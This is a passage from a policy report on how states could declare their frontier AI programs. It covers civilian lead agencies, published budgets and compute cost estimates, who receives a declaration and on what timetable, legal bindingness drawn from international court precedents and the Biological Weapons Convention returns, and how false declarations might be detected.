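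## A civilian lead agency and a published budget

The last two items in the pledge are the civilian agency in charge and the money spent. Sites and chips are physical, but a government could name an agency and publish a budget without changing much. The value of these two items depends on the agency's powers and how detailed the budget is.

### What naming an agency commits a state to

A lead agency is the government body a state names as responsible for a program and answerable for its declaration. "Civilian" means only that the agency is not part of the armed forces. Four more facts help show whether it is really in charge.

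| Question | An agency in charge | An agency in name only |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the computers? | It does, and it decides which training runs go ahead | The defense ministry does, and lends it time on them |
| Who appoints its head? | The head of government, with the legislature's consent | The defense minister, who may choose a serving officer |
| Who may see classified work? | Its cleared staff, for every AI program the state has | Its staff, for whatever the military chooses to share |
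| Who signs the declaration? | Somebody with authority over every program on it | A spokesperson or diplomat |

Access to classified work probably matters most for the pledge, because officials can't declare a program they don't know about. Control of the computers matters too. For a US government AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. A declaration doesn't require such a board, but a body that has to approve every training run is much less likely to omit one from the declaration by mistake.

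### The Atomic Energy Commission

At the start of 1947, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories, factories and bombs from the US Army. Under the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the president appointed the Commission's five members with the Senate's consent. An earlier bill had stalled in the Senate partly because it allowed military appointees to run the proposed body. That body's two most powerful posts were meant for civilians, but the president could fill them with military appointees by declaring a security threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

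The US Atomic Energy Commission was civilian, but it made weapons. The law let it produce atomic bombs as long as the president consented at least once a year. A member of the armed forces had to head its military division. A committee of Army and Navy representatives had a right to know about all its weapons work and could take objections to the secretaries of their departments, who could appeal to the president. Under civilian management, the US stockpile grew from about a dozen bombs in 1947 to more than 31,000 warheads in 1967. The military also gained custody of nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onward, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. A state could therefore name a civilian agency to lead its AI development and still be building weapons as fast as possible.

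The commission did have one power that would be extremely useful for a declaration. The law made it the owner of all the enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Nobody else could hold the material without its permission. Its records should therefore have covered all of this material except what the president ordered it to hand to the armed forces. No agency has a similar monopoly over AI chips, most of which belong to companies, so a lead agency for AI would have to rely on what others reported to it.

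The same law would have made a declaration almost impossible. It restricted all data on making atomic weapons or their materials unless the commission decided that publishing it was safe. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The commission could not discuss industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A government that created an AI agency with similar secrecy rules would need to exempt the declaration in the law.

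### NASA and the secret agency beside it

The U.S. Congress' *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958) founded NASA as a civilian agency and gave it control of American space activities, except those mainly concerned with weapons, military operations or defense. The Defense Department kept those, and the president decided which agency would run a disputed project. NASA's head and deputy head had to come from civilian life.

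The law also required the president to give Congress a yearly account of the space work of "all agencies of the United States". But a later clause barred classified information from the account unless the president had declassified it, so a foreign reader would have had no way to tell what, if anything, was missing.

On 6 September 1961, the Pentagon and the CIA created the National Reconnaissance Office to manage their spy planes and satellites. *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008) recounts that the office's name was secret and the existence of its program was top secret. A congressional report accidentally revealed the name in 1973, and *The Washington Post* then published a long article about the office. The government did not officially acknowledge the office until the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), 31 years after its founding.

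Part of the work had started in the open. The Air Force's satellite project, SAMOS, was listed in the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory in April 1961. In Richelson's account, a particular reason for the secrecy was that President Kennedy and his advisers worried Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites that the United States openly acknowledged, as they had shot down an American U-2 spy plane the year before. A state can therefore hide a program without planning an attack, although its rival may find that hard to believe.

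NASA even helped conceal a secret program. After a U-2 spy plane disappeared in May 1960, the agency announced that one of its weather research planes had gone missing over Turkey. The Soviet Union then revealed that it had the pilot alive.

NASA was a real civilian agency that published most of its work, but its mandate had an exception for defense. Moscow would have learned nothing about the rest of the American space program from a declaration that named only NASA. An AI agency with the same exception would leave the same gap, so its mandate should include military and intelligence AI, at least for compiling the declaration.

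### American and British candidates

The US Energy Department, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories and weapons work, runs the Genesis Mission. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the president's order in the Federal Register, makes the energy secretary responsible for a computing platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud services. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Under Secretary Darío Gil leads the mission within the department.

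The order already requires some of the paperwork for a declaration. It gave the secretary 90 days to identify the federal computing resources the mission could use, including those available through companies. The secretary must also report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities and its partnerships. But the order does not require the secretary to publish this report or send it to Congress, and the report does not have to list training runs or give a total cost.

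The secretary's authority is also limited to the Energy Department. The think tank LawAI points out that the order directs only that department to take specific actions, and calls the coordination with other agencies "more aspirational". The secretary could vouch for the national laboratories, but not for the Pentagon or the National Security Agency (NSA).

The department does have staff who can handle secret AI work, including those who test Claude in a Top Secret environment. No other part of the US government had regularly run classified tests on frontier models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 guide to who does what in Washington and Beijing.

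The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows more about testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it has little power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models, and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. Officials could presumably stop it from publishing a declaration too.

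An executive order that same month added a classified process for judging models' hacking abilities. National security agencies and CAISI lead the process, which encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Participation is also voluntary. If companies cooperate, the NSA could know more about unreleased models than most civilian agencies do.

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the science and technology department, so it is clearly civilian. Like CAISI, it studies what models can do, and it tests them by agreement because Britain has not passed an AI law compelling companies to take part. Neither body controls its government's computers or has any obvious way to find out how many chips the armed forces own. They could check the technical entries in a declaration, but they would be poor choices to sign it.

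### China's ministries and the problem of the signature

China divides the work even more widely. Asia Society describes four civilian bodies with large roles:

- The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments.
- The industry ministry deals with industrial policy and technical standards.
- The National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and data-center infrastructure.
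- The science ministry funds research.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions rather than a counterpart to CAISI, despite its name. It does not test models itself, though several of its members do. China's armed forces follow AI through their own commission.

China's foreign ministry represents the country in international AI talks, but it lacks the rank to direct the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration or the military. Its signature on a declaration would show that diplomats had received a list, but not that anyone had checked it with the generals. Asia Society calls the wider problem an "expertise-authority gap", because in both countries the people who understand frontier models often lack authority over them.

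Two signatures would solve most of this problem. The head of the lead agency would sign the figures, which the agency's staff can check. Someone who commands both civilian and military bodies would have to sign the statement that the state has no other program. In the United States that person is the president, and in China it is Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and its Central Military Commission. Neither would check a chip count personally, but both could order every agency to answer, and a false statement would embarrass them far more than it would an under-secretary.

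### What governments already publish about military money

A resolution introduced a standard form for governments to report military spending in December 1980, according to the United Nations General Assembly's *A/RES/70/21* (2015). The full version is a grid that divides spending on personnel, operations, equipment, construction and research among the army, navy, air force and other forces. States can also use a simplified form or report a single figure, and those that spend nothing can file a "nil report", according to *Military Expenditure*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

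Most states still do not report their military spending to the United Nations. The UN's *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2004) contains reports from 67 governments. By 2019, a UN report with the same title had only 28. UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) gives totals of 58 for 2024 and 66 for 2025, but even 66 is only about a third of the UN's members. An easy form is evidently not enough to make governments report. They would be more likely to report an AI budget as part of a pledge between a few rivals, each of which would notice if another stopped.

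The United States publishes even less about its intelligence spending. A 2007 law requires it to disclose how much Congress provides for national intelligence each year, and the Pentagon gives a separate total for military intelligence. For 2024 these were $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion, or about $106 billion together. The government does not break them down by agency or program. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Reconnaissance Office alone was getting about $10 billion a year, which nobody could have worked out from the published total. Outsiders can spot a sudden jump in spending from a single total, but they can't tell what caused it.

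The Manhattan Project shows how a government can hide a program's spending altogether. By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. The Army placed much of the money under vague headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1943, Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending asked about an enormous plant in Washington state, but Truman dropped the matter at the request of Secretary of War Henry Stimson. In 1944, Stimson told a few House and Senate leaders what the money was for, and they helped get it approved without explaining its purpose to their colleagues.

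This secrecy worked better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project. A missing budget line is only one of many clues available to a rival. But if Congress had received an honest budget, many more people would have known about the project, and some would probably have talked.

### What 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost

An AI program with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for a very large training run. The estimate below uses the 2025 chip price from Scher and colleagues, $500,000 for 16 H100s, and this state's usual 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent. The other prices are rough assumptions.

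| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 × $31,250 | $3.1 billion |
| Servers, network and storage | A quarter of the chip cost | $0.8 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment | 107 MW of IT power × $12 million | $1.3 billion |
| **Total to build** | | **$5.2 billion** |
| Electricity for a year | 150 MW × 8,760 hours × $80 per MWh | $0.1 billion |

Electricity is a small part of the cost, so a government that could afford the chips could easily afford to run them. Newer chips would make the program cheaper. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. The B200, a Blackwell chip, does the work of 2.5 H100s, so the program would need 40,000 B200s, costing at most $1.6 billion. B200s also use less power for the same work. With the other assumptions unchanged, the program's total cost would fall to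 about $3 billion.

The United States could hide either sum. Its military spending was $954 billion in 2025, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). Building the more expensive version and running it for a year would take under 0.6% of that, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took of wartime spending. The cost is also about 5% of the total intelligence budget, which could cover it without any visible change if other programs shrank.

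A smaller power would find this much harder. Spain spent $40.2 billion on its military in 2025, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*. The same program would take 13% of that in a single year, or about 3.5% a year if the government spread construction over four years, and legislators and generals would surely ask where the money had gone.

Concealment also becomes harder as programs grow. The largest site, Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Even at the lower price, a copy would cost about $34 billion, roughly a third of the total US intelligence budget. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) projects from the growth in computing that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, more than the US military budget. If the forecast is even roughly right,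 no government could hide a program at the top of the range for long. The programs that budgets fail to reveal would then mostly be efficient ones that stay well below that scale.

### Useful budget lines

A published budget should let others compare the money with the sites, chips and training runs on the other lists. Suppose the fictional state publishes this one for the site with 30,000 H100-equivalents, which a contractor runs for the defense ministry:

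| Line | Entry for the year |
|---|---|
| Computing bought | 10,000 H100-equivalents, $313 million |
| Computing rented | 5,000 H100-equivalents all year, $88 million |
| Computing donated | 20 million H100-equivalent hours, worth $40 million |
| Electricity | 45 MW all year, $32 million |
| Staff | 400 people, $160 million |
| Other contracts | Four named companies, $127 million |
| **Total** | **$760 million** |
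| Classified share | 45%, or $342 million |

The electricity entry matches the site's declared 45 MW. An entry of $64 million would suggest either very expensive power or a second site. A program that borrowed all its chips would still have to pay researchers, so the staff line would expose it. Naming the contractors lets rivals check other sources, such as company accounts and job advertisements.

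A state could publish the classified share of its program without describing the classified work, so that others would know how much they can't examine. An auditor with security clearance could make the figure more credible by confirming that the state had counted all its classified AI training. Without this check, an agency could keep the percentage low by leaving secret spending out of both the classified amount and the total.

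How the form defines AI spending matters as much as which budget lines it includes. Jade Guiberteau Ricard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted by Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, warns that NATO's new spending targets could blur the boundary between military spending and other "defence- and security-related" spending. A state could similarly move spending on AI training into its science or health budget. The form should therefore classify spending by what it buys, whichever ministry pays.

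Genesis shows how far the answers can differ. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, gives these figures:

- About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion.
- Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help.
- The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, which both chambers of Congress rejected.
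- A Senate committee's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work at three of the department's offices.

The government could truthfully put the program's cost at less than half a billion dollars or at more than seven billion. The figures cover different bodies and probably different periods, so adding them up would be misleading. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. A fixed form that recorded the money actually spent during the year and its sources could help settle such disputes.

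The form should also describe what the program does, because the program's title may mislead. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 18 newly selected projects, out of 297 in the mission's first year, as work on "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". A foreign analyst who saw only those words beside a large sum might think the program was a race to build a machine smarter than any human.

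### Money that a budget would miss

State-owned companies can pay for AI from their own revenue, which may never pass through the government's budget. In 2024, state-controlled China Telecom said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. Military budgets have the same problem. A researcher quoted in Dawn says Iran pays for part of its military, including missiles and drones, with oil revenue that its official figures leave out. Since state ownership is one of the tests for a state program, the declaration should include what state-owned firms spend on large training runs, even if none of the money came from the treasury.

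Private spending is harder to make visible. At the White House in January 2025, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers. The US government was not among the investors, so a public budget might have shown none of this spending. Most frontier AI is privately funded, and the lists of sites and chips would have to cover it. Companies would resist publishing their costs, and a pledge about state programs gives a government little reason to demand them.

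Donated computing can exceed a program's own budget. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by early October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had offered Genesis $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, about five times the amount in the Senate draft. The dollar value of donated computing is uncertain, because a company may price it at list price even if providing it costs much less. Recording the hours of computing, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

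Agencies can also give each other free help. NASA's founding law let it use other agencies' equipment "with or without reimbursement" and let those agencies transfer space vehicles to it free of charge. If a defense ministry lent an AI agency 10,000 chips for free, the AI agency's budget would not change. The form should record such loans as donated computing.

Renting may be the easiest way to hide a large run. Renting 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at $2 each per hour would cost about $430 million, which is less than a tenth of the cost of building the site and under 0.05% of the US military budget. The government would own no new chips or buildings. If a contractor rented the computing and billed the ministry for "research services", even an honest official might enter it under the wrong heading. The rental line should therefore cover computing that contractors rent with public money,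 and contracts should require them to report the hours.

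## Who receives the declaration, when, and how far it binds

A state could publish some facts about its frontier AI development, share others only with a rival government, and give the most sensitive only to an international body. It must also decide how often to report and whether to make the declaration legally binding.

### Three audiences

Publishing a declaration lets the largest number of people look for mistakes. An engineer who had worked at an undeclared site, a local journalist or a research group such as Epoch AI could notice that the site was missing. But competitors, saboteurs and every foreign government could read the declaration too.

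A rival government can check the entries against its own intelligence, so more detail is useful to it. It is also the reader most likely to use that detail against the declaring state. Two rivals could agree not to publish each other's lists, as the superpowers did with missile coordinates under START, but neither could take back information it had already shared.

An international body is worth adding only if its staff can analyze what they receive. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned germ weapons since 1975, has no such staff. Its members file yearly returns about their laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. The unit that distributes the returns has an approved staff of four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025).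 Even a return marked "restricted" is open to all 189 member states, so a government that sent its chip list to such a unit would in effect be sharing it with every member. A state could declare more to a body with its own inspectors and secrecy rules like the OPCW's than it would to a rival, but no such body exists for AI.

| Item | Public | Rival government | International body with analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
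| Sites | Number of sites and their total power | Coordinates, users, power and construction stage of each | The same, with building plans |
| Chips | National total, in a band | Total for each site, by chip model | Serial numbers, if it can inspect |
| Training runs | Number in each size band last year | Advance notice of state runs; dates and size bands of finished private ones | Measured FLOP for each run |
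| Lead agency | Name, powers and signatures | The same, with an official to contact | The same |
| Budget | Total and classified share | Every line, with named contractors | Contracts and the auditor's report |

The public would learn that the fictional state has three sites, 450 MW of power and between 200,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. The public figures include the number of sites because the chip range alone could hide the smallest one. Only the rival would receive the sites' coordinates, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk that an attacker uses the list to pick targets.

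Keeping both a public and a confidential version of an AI declaration is practical. The United States and Belgium each filed both a public and a restricted BWC return for 2023, according to *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024). The public version should summarize the confidential one, because a contradiction between them would look like deceit.

### What the United States and China should not share

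Recent advice on US-China talks mostly concerns how to test AI models, and it sets fairly narrow limits on what to share. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants the two governments to compare ways of testing for extreme risks. But he says neither should reveal how it tries to make models disclose sensitive data, or what specialist knowledge it feeds into models in fields such as biology. He also wants Washington to consult AI developers so that officials don't accidentally reveal trade secrets.

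None of the five items in the declaration would require a state to share any of this. But a count of China's chips would show how well export controls were working, so it could easily bring the dispute over those controls back into the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advise keeping export controls out of the talks, along with Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to restrict its open models. The two governments could start with sites and agencies and discuss chips separately.

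MacCarthy and Schonander would probably consider even that too ambitious. They want a modest exchange of technical methods and would leave any limits on AI until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. They report that other analysts would go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, favors agreements that place some constraints on both countries' AI, and Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines.

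Who attends also matters. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more scientists into unofficial dialogues, with help from the US national laboratories. These dialogues would be a good place to try out a blank declaration form, because participants could argue about definitions before either government disclosed anything.

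### A timetable for a fast-changing field

BWC members report by 15 April on the previous calendar year. Suppose an AI declaration used the same calendar, and the fictional state's largest site held 150,000 H100-equivalents on 31 December. If the site doubled every seven months, as the world's largest has, it would hold about 210,000 by the time the state reported the figure and almost 700,000 when the next report was due.

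Information about models would go out of date even faster. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software flaws, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5. A state following the BWC's calendar would not have to report any of this until April 2027.

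A yearly report therefore suits only the items that change slowly. The following timetable assumes that the state has already passed a law requiring its companies to report.

| When | What the state provides |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The signed pledge, the name of the lead agency and a list of state programs |
| Day 10 | Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 40 | Sites with more than 10,000 |
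| Day 120 | The remaining sites and holdings, and the first budget |
| Every 90 days | Chip holdings, site capacity and construction progress |
| Every year | Budget, growth plans and a newly signed statement that no other program exists |
| After a decision to build | An entry for the new site |
| Two weeks before a state training run | The site, dates and size band |
| Within 30 days of the end of a private run | Its entry in the register |
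| Within 10 days of a question | A written answer |

If the state counted its chips every 90 days and took another 30 days to report them, the latest figure would be at most about four months old. The same site would grow by about half in that time, which is still a large change, but a rival could allow for it.

Each question sent through the channel for questions should refer to a particular entry or missing site, so that neither side can use the channel to demand general information. The state could decline to answer, but only in writing, and both sides would keep a record. Corrections should go through the same channel. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could carry these messages, if both governments staffed it with people who understood the entries.

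### How France bound itself by press conference

A government can make a legally binding promise without signing a treaty. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part in the case, but in 1974 its leaders made a series of public statements, which the court's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974) lists in order.

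On 8 June the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to test underground once that summer's tests were over. A diplomatic note two days later called the coming tests the last of their type "in the normal course of events". On 25 July the president told reporters he had made clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. On 11 October the defense minister twice ruled out atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone pointed out that he had not added "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

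The Court ruled that these statements, taken together, legally bound France. A state can bind itself through a public statement if it intends to, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts the promise. The Court also found that France had not kept the power to change its mind arbitrarily. Australia had wanted the tests to stop, so the Court decided the case no longer had any purpose.

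Australia's attorney-general had said in September that the French statements fell far short of an undertaking. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the decision, argues that the Court chose not to rule on whether the tests were illegal, and that nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavorable ruling. The judges may therefore have had a reason to read more into the statements than another court would.

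France has kept its promise, but the promise covered only atmospheric nuclear tests. When France resumed underground testing in the Pacific in 1995, the Court refused to reopen New Zealand's case because the 1974 judgment had also dealt only with atmospheric tests. Similarly, a pledge not to "pretrain" frontier models in secret would leave a state free to carry out reinforcement learning in secret.

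### Which words bind a state

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, drew on this case in writing ten guiding principles on unilateral declarations. Under these principles, a declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific, and any doubt about its scope favors the narrower duty. How far it binds also depends on the circumstances and on other states' reactions.

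| Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "We undertake to list every state program before its training begins" | Binding, if the state shows that it means to be bound |
| "We will shortly publish our sites" | Probably too vague to bind |
| "We intend to be as open as possible" | Political |
| "This is a political commitment and creates no legal obligations" | Political, however precise the rest is |

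The second example resembles a real case. In 2006 the Court found that Rwanda was not bound by its justice minister's statement that it would shortly withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties, partly because the statement gave no timetable. Other states also doubted that the security promises the nuclear powers made in 1995 were binding, and the Commission thought the wording of those promises justified the doubt.

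Whether a declaration binds the state also depends on who makes it. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, while other officials need authority in the area concerned, so the signature of a lead agency's head might not be enough. In the United States and China, the pledge already needs the president's signature, which would settle the question of authority.

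The pledge should be public even if the data is not. Publication is good evidence that a state meant to commit itself, while a private promise may lead to years of argument about what was said. A private promise to one government can still bind a state towards that government. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to it.

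Making a pledge legally binding would not help a rival much in practice. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so one could not normally sue the other for breaking it. Binding force would mainly increase the damage to a state's reputation if it broke the pledge, and give its own lawyers a reason to object to a secret program. Those lawyers might also insist on vaguer wording because the pledge would be binding.

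A sensible compromise would make a few short promises legally binding: that the state runs no unlisted program, that it will answer questions, and that it will give notice before withdrawing. The figures could remain a political commitment, so that an honest mistake in a chip count would not break international law. The text should say which parts are legally binding and avoid the phrase "politically binding". BWC members used that phrase for their returns in 1986, and Shearer and colleagues found that members still disagree about whether it obliges them to file.

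### Withdrawal and changes of government

A state cannot revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, according to the International Law Commission. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on what the declaration says about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. The last of these has strict limits, and two rivals would probably disagree about whether a major advance in AI qualified, a dispute that a withdrawal clause would avoid.

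Six months' notice of withdrawal seems reasonable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three, but six would give the rival two more quarterly updates before the state left. The state would have to keep reporting throughout and file a final declaration at the end. A government that wanted to start a secret program could lie during this period, so the clause would mainly help with governments that wanted to leave openly.

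Governments are more likely to stop reporting, as China did with its civil plutonium figures, than to withdraw. The pledge could therefore treat an update more than 60 days late as notice of withdrawal, so that the government would have to explain a silence that others might otherwise overlook.

The promise would legally survive an election, because it binds the state rather than the leader who made it. Even a defect in domestic law may not release the state. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note recognizing Venezuela's sovereignty over a group of islands. The note turned out to be void under Colombian law because he had lacked the authority to send it, yet Colombia has not challenged its international validity. But a new government can in practice stop cooperating on its first day. President Trump revoked the American reporting rule for large AI training runs within 15 months of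 President Biden's order creating it. A statute would offer more protection than an order, since repealing it would take a vote in the legislature.

### Making disclosure depend on a rival

A declaration by one state creates no duty for another unless the other clearly accepts the declaration. A government that wants its rival to reciprocate must therefore make its own pledge conditional on the rival doing so.

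A state could make its declaration take effect only when its rival published a matching one. This would protect the state from giving away information without getting any in return, but if both governments did it, neither would ever have to disclose anything. They could avoid this by agreeing to publish on the same day. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a similar arrangement from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but neither made its policy depend on the other's.

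A state could also start alone and continue only if its rival follows within a year. This avoids the deadlock and limits the loss to a few reports. The rival should count as following if it uses the same form and thresholds, however much compute it has, since a state with 20,000 H100-equivalents can disclose as fully as one with 300,000.

The clause should also apply item by item. If the rival stopped reporting its chips, the state could withhold its own chip figures but would have to keep declaring its sites. A broader response could end the whole exchange, as happened with New START. The channel for questions should stay open whatever happens, because both sides would need it most during a dispute.

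### Whether to go first

The state that declares first may give up information for nothing. A rival that had only a rough idea of the fictional state's chips could use the declaration to plan its own purchases more precisely, and it might learn about the 45 MW site for the first time. If the rival then refuses to declare anything, the first state can stop updating its list but can't take back what it has already disclosed.

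This objection applies much more to some items than others. A state gives away almost nothing by naming its lead agency or listing sites that researchers have already found in satellite images. Old chip counts are also fairly safe to reveal, because a total from 14 months ago could be only a quarter of today's if the stock had doubled every seven months, but a figure that old wouldn't reassure anyone. The location of a small site, however, stays sensitive for as long as the building stands.

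A state could therefore begin by declaring its agency, budget total and best-known sites, add its chip totals later, and withhold small sites and advance notices until its rival matched the earlier steps. Going first would also let it design the form, which other states might copy instead of negotiating their own. A rival that did not complete the form would then have to explain why it could not give information that another government had already given.

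The first state to make a declaration would gain something even if no other state followed. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts on the BWC returns, and many national delegations told them that collecting the information had helped them understand their own country's research and find gaps in its rules. A government that tried to list all its AI programs might discover some that its leaders did not know about.

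### Four decades of biological weapons returns

The returns filed under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are a long-running test of whether states follow each other in voluntary disclosure. Members began filing them in 1987, partly to make up for the treaty's lack of inspections. 2021 was the first year in which more than half the members filed. States filed 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). The 2024 total was a record, but only about 60% of the membership. In 2025, 108 states had filed by 12 September.

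The support unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, said in August 2025 that 63 states had filed in each of the previous six years, and that the number that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Only 67 returns arrived by the April deadline in 2025, up from 39 in 2020.

Far fewer states publish their returns than file them. In 2023 the public could read 31 of the 104 returns that Shearer and colleagues counted. In August 2025 it could read 35% of returns, which came from less than a fifth of all members.

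The quality of the returns is harder to measure because nobody formally reviews them. Experts told Shearer and colleagues that they worried about missing and inaccurate information. Some errors were honest, since governments differed over what counts as biodefense. But several experts thought that states shared only what they wanted to and were unlikely to include anything incriminating or unavailable elsewhere. The Soviet Union filed returns in the late 1980s while running the largest biological weapons program in history. Feakes said that the returns are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

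This record supports starting with items that take little effort to declare. Many governments do not file, but dozens have kept filing for years, so they evidently find the effort acceptable. Newcomers can begin with a single easy form, such as a summary of their laws, and add others in later years, according to BWPP (2023). Nine states filed for the first time in the first eight months of 2025. Training probably helped too, as the support unit had held 55 sessions since 2022.

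The record gives much less reason to expect that other states will follow in declaring sensitive facts. The returns may have spread partly because they reveal so little. They also spread far too slowly to keep pace with AI, although a pledge between two or three rivals would not need 100 participants.

The BWC also shows how a form can become outdated. Members last made major changes to the BWC form in 1991 and minor ones in 2011. They were still negotiating reforms in August 2026, and each member can block an agreement. Russia and Iran had raised objections, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), and the chair warned that some decisions might not take effect until 2032. An AI form should therefore have a fixed date each year for revising its definitions as well as its thresholds.

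Even a well-designed declaration achieves little if nobody reads it. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the national officials responsible for the biological returns. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' returns, and 59% hardly ever or never did, but 77% of those who answered thought that discussing the returns collectively would be worthwhile. Rival AI powers would have a stronger motive to read each other's declarations, but a scheduled meeting after each yearly report, where their technical staff went through the entries together, would still help.

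## How a false or incomplete declaration could be noticed

A declaration can be wrong in several ways, and each takes different evidence to discover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into two goals, each with two parts. The first goal is to check that a state used its declared computing as it said and within the agreed rules. The second is to check that the state did no undeclared computing.

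| What others would check | How the fictional state could fail |
|---|---|
| Declared work matches its description | It registers a run as 5 × 10^26 FLOP that really took 10^27 |
| Declared work follows the rules | It openly trains a model that a treaty forbids |
| Known sites do no undeclared work | It lists its largest site but leaves a run there off the register |
| There are no hidden sites or chips | It leaves its smallest site off the list |

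A declaration sets no limits on models, so a state would have few rules to break. Checking the site and chip lists mainly means searching for hidden sites and chips, while checking the register of training runs also requires finding out what known sites are doing. Baker and colleagues point out that a sensible cheat would choose the violation least likely to be detected, so strong checks on one part of the declaration achieve little if another part goes unchecked.

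### Checking the entries against one another

A rival can first check whether the declaration's entries are consistent with each other. At 40% utilization, the fictional state's 300,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If its registered runs total 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 60% of that capacity must have gone to serving models, running experiments or standing idle, and the state should be able to say roughly how much went to each.

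Hours are a better unit for this account than FLOP, because chips that serve users often run at much lower utilization than chips in training. The state has about 2.63 billion H100-equivalent hours a year, which it might explain like this:

| Use | Hours | Share | What a rival could compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered training runs | 1.05 billion | 40% | Dates and sites in the register |
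| Smaller runs and experiments | 0.34 billion | 13% | Yearly totals for each operator |
| Serving models | 0.80 billion | 30% | Number of users, company revenue |
| Idle time, repairs and installation | 0.44 billion | 17% | Electricity use |

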